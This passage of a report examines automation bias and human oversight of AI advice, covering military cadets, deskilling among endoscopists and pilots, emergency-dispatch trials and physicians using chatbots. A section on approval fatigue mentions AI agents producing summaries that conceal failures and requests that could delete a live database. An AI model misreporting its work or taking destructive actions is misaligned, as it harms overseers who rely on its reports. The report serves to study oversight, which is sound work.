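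Cadets also changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they read it was still being tested (4.6 per cent). The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust. A well-tested system usually deserves more trust, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

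### Training or selection?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the result as evidence that training works. It also described the adviser as a chatbot, although participants saw only a recommendation on the aircraft's identity. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the paper, was more cautious. He told Defense One that the result suggests training "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military today. The paper says it cannot prove that training made the difference.

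Comparing the cadets with the public cannot show that training made the difference, because the groups differed in other ways. West Point selects its cadets, and they choose a career in which they may have to identify real aircraft, so they may have been more careful than the public before their first lesson. They were also much better at the task. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets also took part three years later, when people had more experience with AI, and they all attended one American institution.

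The statistical model adjusts for some of these differences, including practice scores, but not for motivation or carefulness, which nobody measured. It also gives little support to the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets. Across both groups, people who knew more about AI or had more experience with it were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. The study measured AI knowledge with only two factual quiz questions, so it could have missed a real benefit. But the cadets' advantage remained after the adjustment, so something other than their measured knowledge of AI must explain much of it.

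A better test would randomly assign cadets to either a course on AI advice or a different course, then give both groups the aircraft task. Testing new cadets in their first week would also help. If they already resisted wrong advice as well as the older cadets did, selection would be the more likely explanation.

### Government courses in AI literacy

Governments are already relying on training. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI by October 2024. The declaration urges states to train people who use or approve such systems, so that they understand the systems' limits and are less prone to automation bias.

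The US Department of Defense published an AI education strategy in 2020 that distinguishes six groups, from people who lead AI work to those who only use the product. Its training includes online courses, live sessions in small groups and a final project at work. Stanford University runs a short AI course for congressional staff. Japan's defence ministry issued its first basic policy on AI in 2024, under which AI should assist human judgement. The country's air force has stressed AI literacy education for its personnel.

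The most useful lesson for the duty officer may be that a model can handle a situation badly if its training data included few similar examples. An officer who knows this has a reason to look twice at an unusual track, such as an airliner with a faulty transponder. She would not have that reason if she knew only the software's overall accuracy.

Britain has concentrated on teaching officials to challenge each other. After an official inquiry criticised the intelligence behind the Iraq war, the Ministry of Defence published *The Good Operation* in 2018, a handbook on how to pose a "reasonable challenge" to a plan. The ministry also has a handbook on red teaming, in which an independent group looks for weaknesses in a plan or its assumptions. It has had an office for this kind of work since 2022. Officials could question an AI system's recommendation in the same way.

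These methods suit a government that has days or weeks to decide whether to go to war. The duty officer has 60 seconds, which is too little time to assemble a red team. But a red team could examine the software beforehand and find tracks that it mislabels. Her training could then use those tracks as realistic examples for the kind of failure exposure that worked in Berlin.

Other programmes teach through games and fiction. In *Intelligence Rising*, participants play the leaders of countries such as the United States and China and decide how to use AI. Britain's defence laboratory has commissioned science-fiction writers to imagine future threats, and in one story, commanders break the rules of war while experimenting with AI. A vivid story may be easier to remember than a lecture, but operators who remember that AI can be wrong may still not notice when it is.

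A ministry can count how many officials complete a course, but that count, like the completed checklists in Ontario's hospitals, doesn't show whether the course works. To find out, the ministry would have to give graduates some right and some wrong recommendations and compare their answers with those of similar officials who had not yet taken the course. Senior leaders make the most serious decisions but may have the least time for the course or the test.

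A short course could do harm if it gives officials just enough knowledge to feel confident, because they may then rely on AI more without becoming better at finding its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite Horowitz and Kahn, who found that automation bias follows a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

### How long the effects last

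The Berlin experiments don't show that the effects of failure exposure last beyond a day. Bahner and colleagues tested their students immediately after the practice, and the extra checking that Reichenbach and colleagues observed lasted through their two-hour session. The duty officer might wait months for the software's next serious mistake. Without regular refreshers or unaided practice, she could lose the benefit of the training by then.

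Training in fault diagnosis can help for longer, but which faults it helps with depends on the method. Forty students from technical subjects took one of three five-hour courses on a simulated process-control task and were tested immediately afterwards, then again two and six weeks later. Students who had repeatedly drilled particular faults were best at diagnosing those faults. A course that combined attention-management practice with situation-awareness training helped more with faults they had not met before. An air-defence post probably needs both kinds of training, because some of the software's errors recur and others are new.

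The Berlin researchers also did not test whether people who had seen one aid fail were more careful with a different one. Their results give some reason to doubt it, since the lesson did not carry over even from the aid's alarms to its diagnoses. But earlier work by Muir and Moray (1996), which Bahner and colleagues cite, found that distrust can spread from one function of a system to another, so the question is not settled.

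A software update could create the same problem at the officer's own post. Suppose the old version often mislabelled airliners with faulty transponders, and she learned to check for this. The new version may label those airliners correctly but confuse a medical helicopter with a military one. Her old check would still use part of her 60 seconds but would not catch the new mistake. Before she relies on the new version, the post's staff would need to look for its errors and let her practise catching them.

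## How can skills and attention be kept up between emergencies?

In the quiet months after her training, the duty officer can lose the skill of classifying tracks without the software. Her attention can also lapse, because complacency can stop her looking for wrong labels that she could still recognise. The usual remedy for lost skill is practice without the software, while planted test cases, breaks and rotation are meant to protect attention. Both losses lead to missed errors, so people easily confuse them. A much-discussed study of lost skill among doctors may have measured lost attention instead.

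### Detection rates in Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured this rate at four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot polyps in late 2021. From then on, the AI switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

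In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4 per cent). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With the AI switched on, the rate in the later period was 25.3 per cent, not significantly different from the unaided rate before.

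If the AI did cause the fall, it also casts doubt on trials that show a benefit from AI. Those trials compare examinations with and without AI, often done by the same doctors. Budzyń and colleagues point out that AI could look helpful in such a trial partly because using it has made the doctors worse when they work without it.

There are several reasons to doubt that AI was the cause. The study had no comparison clinics without AI over the same months, so a change in the season or patients could have contributed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload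 could have lowered the detection rate. The two clinics with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an ordinary period follows an unusually good one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists, attributes deskilling to less independent practice, but the Polish doctors still had plenty of it, which supports Osmani. They did at least 648 unaided examinations in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one. If AI caused the fall, it more probably affected how carefully they looked when it was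 off.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the study's own title, offer a more favourable reading. They argue that doctors who can rely on AI to point out polyps may put more effort into other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study didn't measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. In a reply to this and other letters, its researchers describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for proper trials.

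### What happened when the AI was taken away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the rates in the first row of the table are not comparable with those in the other two rows. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies.

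| Examinations with a finding | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends down to about 23 per cent, so a drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The inexperienced doctors had been in the study an average of 17 months longer by the last phase, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

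Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The harm may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI, which would again suggest a change in attention or habit more than a loss of skill. This is little comfort to the duty officer, who would have been using her software until the moment it failed.

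### What airline pilots forget

Pilots may keep some skills much longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots had averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two ever practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, which shows pilots which control movements to make. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

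The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill. Flying to the airport without either aid, they went off course in only 1 of 48 assignments. Their speed control had declined more, especially when they had to break off a landing.

Keeping track of the flight was much harder. Without the flight computer, 15 of the 16 pilots could still tune the radio to a beacon, but seven misjudged where to abandon the landing, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of these errors. The pilots had charts showing what to do, but they did not check often enough where they were and what came next.

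The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and then made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot noticed a problem, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit. All five strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the eleven who did compare them.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they can't show how much skill the pilots had lost. But they describe an experiment that did measure forgetting, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots mostly kept their well-learned control skills but became considerably worse at remembering procedures, doing mental calculations and picturing the aircraft's position.

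About every two minutes during the 747 flights, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, and 7 per cent of the time without either aid. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers think pilots keep their skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they daydream. The correlation can't establish this, because pilots who find navigation difficult may be the ones who leave it to the computer.

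### How much unaided work is enough?

The officer's most vulnerable skill is probably the one the pilots struggled with, which is keeping track of a changing situation and noticing when something doesn't fit. Unaided work preserves that skill only if she has to use it. Casner and colleagues warn that moving the controls to follow a flight director probably does not keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp. Similarly, an officer who types in classifications while the software's labels are on the screen isn't practising how to work them out herself. The post has to hide the labels and let her build the air picture from radar returns and flight plans.

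When she works without the software, she also misses its correct warnings. The post could reduce this risk by leaving the software running in the background and having it interrupt her only when it labels as hostile a track she has classified as civilian. She could also practise on recorded tracks. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that computer-based simulators may be effective for maintaining thinking skills of this kind.

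MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, describes cost-effective upkeep of skills as a problem that has troubled system developers for decades. Soldiers, for example, must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real. American aviation rules offer a rough precedent. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly alone by sight, but the right to fly by instruments, which demands more thinking, lapses after six months. These rules set minimums for people who have not flown at all, so they don't cover how often an air-defence officer who works with software every night should work without it.

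No trial appears to have compared different amounts of unaided work, such as one shift a week and one a month. In the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of their examinations in the later period without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, a large amount of unaided work did not prevent it. Practice may also need feedback. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out, but an officer who practises on recorded tracks can learn immediately which ones she got wrong.

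Without a tested amount of practice to follow, an organisation has to measure the effect on skills itself. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, gives the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. It recommends that clinics monitor measures such as the detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI. Clinics should consider removing the AI if it does harm, and may need a period without it to see how well doctors perform alone. This position is expert opinion, because the society found no prospective studies to base it on.

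Small audits, such as an annual test with a handful of difficult cases, would not reveal a fall from 90 to 80 per cent correct. To detect it reliably, the post would need about 200 unaided classifications from before the fall and another 200 from after it. It could collect that many from recorded tracks in a few weeks.

### Why people miss rare errors

Attention can fail even when skill is intact. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner.

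A later series of experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people searching for rare targets could still tell targets from other objects but needed more evidence before reporting one. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a short burst of practice with common targets and immediate feedback worked. People then continued to search well for a while after targets became rare again. The duty officer might therefore start a shift with ten minutes of recorded tracks, many of them with wrong labels. She might also reject more correct labels afterwards, so the post would have to count those too.

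A brief return to manual control can also restore attention. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people fly a simulated aircraft for three 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system handled the engines and occasionally failed. Everyone missed many of these failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected significantly more failures than people whose engine task had stayed automated. Handing the task back to everyone at a fixed time worked about as well as handing it back only to those who had been monitoring poorly.

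Ten minutes is probably too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the break from automation more likely reminded people what to look for or made them less passive. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it's unclear whether the benefit would last through a night shift. But the method takes little effort. The post could hide the software's labels for ten minutes every hour or two, when little is happening in the air.

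### Planted test cases

Airports use fake threats to keep baggage screeners attentive. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. When screeners respond, or fail to respond in time, a message reveals that the image was a test. Screeners therefore see targets more often than they would with real threats alone, get immediate feedback, and leave a record of hits and misses.

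That record takes time to become useful. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger concluded that airports need a varied library of images that represents the real threats, and need to combine a large number of results before judging any one screener. For example, an officer who catches 80 per cent of errors in the long run will usually score between 13 and 19 on 20 tests, so her supervisor can learn little from a score of 14.

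The second point matters just as much at an air-defence post. If the planted errors are all obvious, such as a slow airliner on its scheduled route labelled as a fighter, officers will catch them and still miss the convincing ones. The most useful tests would copy errors the software has made. Screeners can also learn to recognise planted images by some small flaw, and officers might learn to recognise artificial tracks in the same way.

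A fake hostile track on a live screen is more dangerous than a fake gun in a suitcase scan. The software would have to block any attempt to fire on the test track, hide it from neighbouring posts and remove it at once if a real alarm sounded. For the riskiest cases, the post should use recorded exercises away from the live screen, even though officers will know they are being tested.

### Breaks, rotation and shifts

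Breaks are the simplest protection against fatigue, but if attention to a quiet screen declines after about half an hour, a break every four hours comes too late. Rotation can come sooner because it doesn't leave the officer idle. She can move to active work, such as checking flight plans or classifying recorded tracks.

Frequent changes have a drawback: an officer who takes over a screen needs time to catch up, like Bainbridge's process operators at the start of a shift. If officers change every 30 minutes, and each needs five minutes to understand the air picture but the previous officer leaves immediately, a poorly informed officer is at the screen for a sixth of the time. The two should overlap for those five minutes, and should postpone the change if a track is in dispute.

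Mitchell and colleagues recommend shared shifts but don't give a schedule. Shared shifts also mean more handovers, so an organisation that introduces them should check whether it has replaced errors caused by fatigue with errors caused by information lost in handovers.

### Approval fatigue among people who supervise AI agents

An engineer who supervises an AI agent can get used to approving its requests because nearly all of them are harmless, a problem known as approval fatigue. Reviewing them is like searching for rare targets, except that the engineer also wants the work finished. If she spends ten seconds on each of 200 requests in a day, she spends 33 minutes in total, but only ten seconds on the one that would delete a live database.

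People save effort by judging whatever is easiest to judge. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts usually work, but agents can produce summaries that conceal a failure. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors compare these summaries with the raw log of the agent's actions.

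It also suggests changing what people review. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the engineer sees how they relate instead of approving each file separately. Software could first check anything that doesn't need judgement. Reviewing in batches suits changes that the engineer can still undo, but it comes too late to prevent a deletion. Organisations can also replace some approvals with fixed limits on what the agent may do.

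Developers are aware of approval fatigue. The sources Mitchell and colleagues cite on it include a 2026 post by the AI company Anthropic, whose title presents an "auto mode" for its coding agent as a safer way to skip permissions. A developer's figures on how often users click "approve" would not be enough to measure fatigue, because an alert engineer should also approve nearly everything if nearly everything is safe.

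### What review times and override rates can reveal

Three patterns in an organisation's records can be signs of fatigue: review times that fall while approvals hold steady, review times that don't rise when cases become more complicated, and a fall in the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that the reviewer rejects. All three also have innocent explanations, because people get faster with experience and software improves.

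Suppose an officer overrides 5 per cent of the software's recommendations in January and 2 per cent in June. The illustrative figures below show two ways this could happen.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | January | June, better software | June, tired officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong ones she rejects | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Right ones she rejects | 10 | 4 | 4 |
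| Override rate | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong ones she accepts | 10 | 4 | 34 |
| Planted errors she catches, out of 20 | 16 | 16 | 6 |

With better software, she still catches 80 per cent of its errors, and only four get past her. If she is tired, she catches 32 per cent, and 34 get past her. The override rate is the same in both cases, so a manager who sees only that number could think an officer is doing well when she needs a rest.

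Planted errors show whether she was tired or the software had improved, because the organisation controls how many there are and how hard they are to spot. The organisation can also have an auditor review a random sample of the recommendations she accepted. In a sample of 100, they would find on average three or four mistakes if she was tired, and fewer than one if the software had improved. The auditor needs more time and information than she had, or they will miss the same convincing errors.

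It also helps to compare how often she overrides the software at the beginning and end of a shift. The software doesn't change overnight, so if she overrides it much less often by morning on similar traffic, she is probably tired. The post should then send her on a break before looking for any other explanation, because an unnecessary break does little harm.

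## What happened when AI advice was tried in emergency medicine?

In two randomised trials, emergency dispatchers used AI advice less than its accuracy justified. In experiments with written cases, clinicians more often relied on AI too much, following advice that researchers had deliberately made wrong or biased. The dispatch trials most closely match the duty officer's 60 seconds because they used live calls. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) searched for studies published from 2021 to August 2026 and found 18, only two of which were randomised trials. It rated one of these at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the other.

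### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it over the phone and talk the caller through chest compressions. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without compressions. Fewer than one in a hundred calls to Copenhagen's emergency line concern a cardiac arrest, and dispatchers recognise about three-quarters of them.

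Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a program that monitored emergency calls. Every second, it estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. If the estimate passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert. If they accepted it, they had instructions to send an ambulance and a physician's vehicle immediately.

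For 16 months, when the program suspected a cardiac arrest during a call, the researchers randomly assigned whether the dispatcher saw the alert or the computer only recorded it. The main analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests and left out all the false alerts.

| Confirmed arrests | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Dispatcher began compression instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
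| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Time from the alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |

None of the first three rows shows a significant difference. In the last row, the time for hidden alerts is counted from when the alert would have appeared, so dispatchers who saw the alert were hardly any quicker.

Across all 169,049 calls it processed, the program detected 85.0 per cent of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers detected 77.5 per cent. In 22 of the 318 arrests with a visible alert, the dispatcher still did not recognise the arrest. The main problem was therefore that dispatchers relied too little on the program, although the trial did not test whether acting on more alerts would have saved lives.

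### Why an accurate alert can change so little

Dispatchers would have recognised most of the correctly flagged arrests without the alert. When the alert was hidden, they still recognised 90.5 per cent of the arrests in the trial, well above their average for all calls. The program seems to have detected mainly the arrests that people also find easy to recognise. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, yet Blomberg and colleagues had planned the size of the trial around a difference of 10. The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. By a rough calculation, its result is compatible with anything from a fall in recognition of about 2 points to a rise of about 7.

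False alarms gave dispatchers a reason to hesitate. The program raised one in only 2.6 per cent of calls without an arrest, but there were so many of these calls that most alerts were wrong:

share of alerts that were right = 944 true alerts ÷ (944 true + about 4,366 false) = 17.8%

When dispatchers suspected a cardiac arrest themselves, they were right 55.8 per cent of the time. Fewer than one in five of the AI's alerts were correct, so dispatchers could easily have learned to ignore them.

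But missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than sending an unnecessary ambulance. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that acting on every alert would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests and send 1,519 more emergency ambulances, an increase of 2.7 per cent in dispatches. That is about 28 extra dispatches for each additional arrest recognised. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances the city has and who else is waiting for them. A dispatcher can't work that out in the middle of a call, so managers would have to decide beforehand what an alert should trigger.

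The dispatchers could also check an alert only by continuing with their own questions. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the program did not explain how it had reached its prediction. If it had displayed the caller's words about the patient's breathing, for example, the dispatcher could have asked about breathing next. Blomberg and colleagues write that, in hindsight, they should have taught dispatchers more about the program.

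The trial had two limitations. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without visible alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better on calls without them, which would hide some of the benefit. The main analysis also excluded false alerts, so it cannot show whether they led dispatchers to send ambulances needlessly.

### Who gets the next ambulance?

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a more successful trial with a different decision, which waiting patient should get the next free ambulance. It took place in two Swedish regions where low-priority patients sometimes outnumber the free ambulances. When an ambulance became available, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare them. In a randomly chosen half of these situations,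 the program marked the patient with the highest predicted risk, in red if its confidence was high and in orange if it was not. The dispatcher made the decision after conferring with the nurses who had taken the calls.

Spangler and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who turned out to have the most abnormal vital signs. Across 1,245 situations, dispatchers were correct 68.3 per cent of the time with the program and 62.5 per cent without it, compared with 55.7 per cent expected from random choice. The improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data can make it non-significant. They also stopped before reaching the planned 1,500 situations because the study had to be included in a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers may have repeated a comparison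 when the program withheld its answer.

The evidence that the advice influenced decisions is much stronger. Dispatchers chose the same patient as the program 80.9 per cent of the time when they saw its choice and 54.0 per cent when they didn't. They also decided faster with the advice, taking a median of 96 seconds from comparison to dispatch, compared with 202 without it, although the researchers had not planned this analysis of timing.

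Dispatchers still sometimes overruled the program when it was right. If they had always followed it, they would have been correct 72.2 per cent of the time. They overruled it in about a fifth of cases, and these figures imply that the program was right about 20 percentage points more often than they were in those cases.

The colours were meant to help dispatchers judge when to follow the advice, but they had no clear effect. The program's choice was correct 78.5 per cent of the time when it was confident and 67.4 per cent when it was not, yet dispatchers followed it about equally often in both cases (81.7 and 80.3 per cent). Spangler and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had followed the program only when it was confident and made the other decisions themselves, 71.8 per cent of decisions would have been correct, almost as many as if they had followed it every time.

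Several differences from Copenhagen could explain why the Swedish advice had more influence. Swedish dispatchers asked for the advice at the moment they had to choose, whereas the Copenhagen cardiac-arrest alert interrupted a conversation. They also needed it more, because their own choices were only slightly better than chance. And following it couldn't send out an unnecessary ambulance, because the ambulance was going to one of the waiting patients anyway. An air-defence officer deciding which of three unidentified tracks to examine first is in a similar position, but one deciding whether to fire is not, because acting on a false alarm can kill people.

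### Advice as an instruction or a description

Changing the wording of AI advice is one of the easiest ways to reduce overreliance. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested this in an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental-health emergency. They could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it identified him as Muslim.

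One group worked without AI. The others received advice from a language model. For half of them the advice was fair, and for the other half it suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some saw the advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a description, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag if the model recommended medical help.

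Without AI, the man's race and religion made no significant difference to clinicians' decisions. When the biased model gave instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. When the same model gave descriptions instead, the ratios were 1.12 and 0.79, and neither was significant. Participants who were not clinicians showed much the same pattern, so clinical experience did not keep the biased instructions from influencing decisions.

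The next table shows how strongly the advice influenced people. A ratio of 1 means that a suggestion to call the police did not change the odds that people called.

| Effect of a suggestion to call the police (odds ratio) | Instruction | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, fair model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Other participants, fair model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Other participants, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

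The descriptions reduced overreliance on the biased model, but they also weakened the fair one. Among non-clinicians, the fair model lost nearly all its influence. Clinicians still gave its descriptions some weight, and the drop from 2.74 to 1.57 is small enough to be chance. It would be a good result if clinicians could disregard the biased flags and still use the fair ones. Adam and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that clinicians may have found the biased model unreasonable because it suggested the police more often overall.

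The evidence for the remedy is also uneven. By a rough calculation from the confidence intervals, changing the wording significantly reduced the disparity by religion, but the reduction by race could be due to chance. The summaries stated race openly, which may have made participants more cautious. The experiment measured whether people treated similar men alike, not whether they sent the right help.

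At the air-defence post, the equivalent change would be to replace "engage" with "this track matches the profile of an attacker". Unlike a checkpoint, this would not slow the officer down. But if she mainly errs by dismissing correct warnings, as happened in Copenhagen, the weaker wording could lead her to dismiss more of them.

### Physicians and wrong advice from ChatGPT

Doctors now also consult general-purpose chatbots, whose mistakes can be fluent and well argued. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians,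 the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those given faulty advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with faulty advice, it would average about 28 points per case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

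These physicians overrelied on AI despite having far more AI training than most users get. The trial doesn't show that the training failed, because it had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. It also had no group without AI, so part of the 14-point difference may come from sound advice helping physicians rather than faulty advice misleading them. Unlike the pathology experiment, the trial didn't record physicians' first judgements, so negative consultations can't be counted.

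A later trial with a similar design tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained errors in three cases. Participants needed at least 10 hours of training on language models, according to the trial listing on DecenTrialz. Half saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

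Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The overall score combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so it doesn't show whether the cues made physicians better at rejecting errors, at accepting good advice, or both. It also doesn't show the separate effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure.

The light is itself automated advice, and it can help only if the three rating models detect ChatGPT's errors. They may detect an error that a researcher planted more easily than one that all four models would make. If all four make the same mistake, a green light could leave the physician more confident than before, much as a second officer reading the same screen can confirm a wrong label. The light works quickly, so it is a more realistic candidate for an emergency than a written exercise. However,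 the Swedish colours suggest that people may ignore such a signal even when it is informative.

Physicians can also fail to benefit from a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians GPT-4 and the rest only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians' median scores were 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The main problem here was underreliance, or at least underuse.

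All three trials used written cases, and none was an emergency. Records from working clinics suggest that both failures can occur together. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of 1,469 consultations at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where a language model advised clinicians through the electronic record. Physicians on the review panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, and 67 of these ended up in the final record. In 118 consultations, a risk in the clinician's first notes was gone from the final version. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 per cent of consultations, although some of those notes may have needed no change. The review had no comparison group, so it can't show how patients would have fared without the model.

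### What the mass-casualty study tested

After the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, one hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, use this example to argue that AI could take over some triage decisions where human oversight would cause unacceptable delay. They presented the paper at I/ITSEC, a conference on military training and simulation.

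Their experiment tested something much narrower. They recruited 263 people online, none with medical or triage experience, to read short scenarios and choose which casualty to treat. The participants then saw a simulated decision-maker choose in a similar scenario and rated how much they trusted it. Some saw an explanation immediately, some could open one with a button, and some had none.

People gave higher trust ratings to a decision-maker that made the same choice they had (odds ratio 1.87). Ratings were lower without an explanation, but not significantly (p = 0.10). Smith and colleagues write that explanations had most effect when people already agreed with the AI, but their statistical model shows no significant interaction between explanation and agreement. Participants never had to accept or reject advice about a casualty, and the scenarios deliberately had no right answer, so the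 study did not measure overreliance or underreliance. Nor did it test the effect of time pressure, which Smith and colleagues leave to future research.

The main result is a reason to be cautious about making trust a goal. An adviser is most useful when it disagrees with a person who is wrong, but people seem to trust it least when it disagrees with them.

### The trials compared

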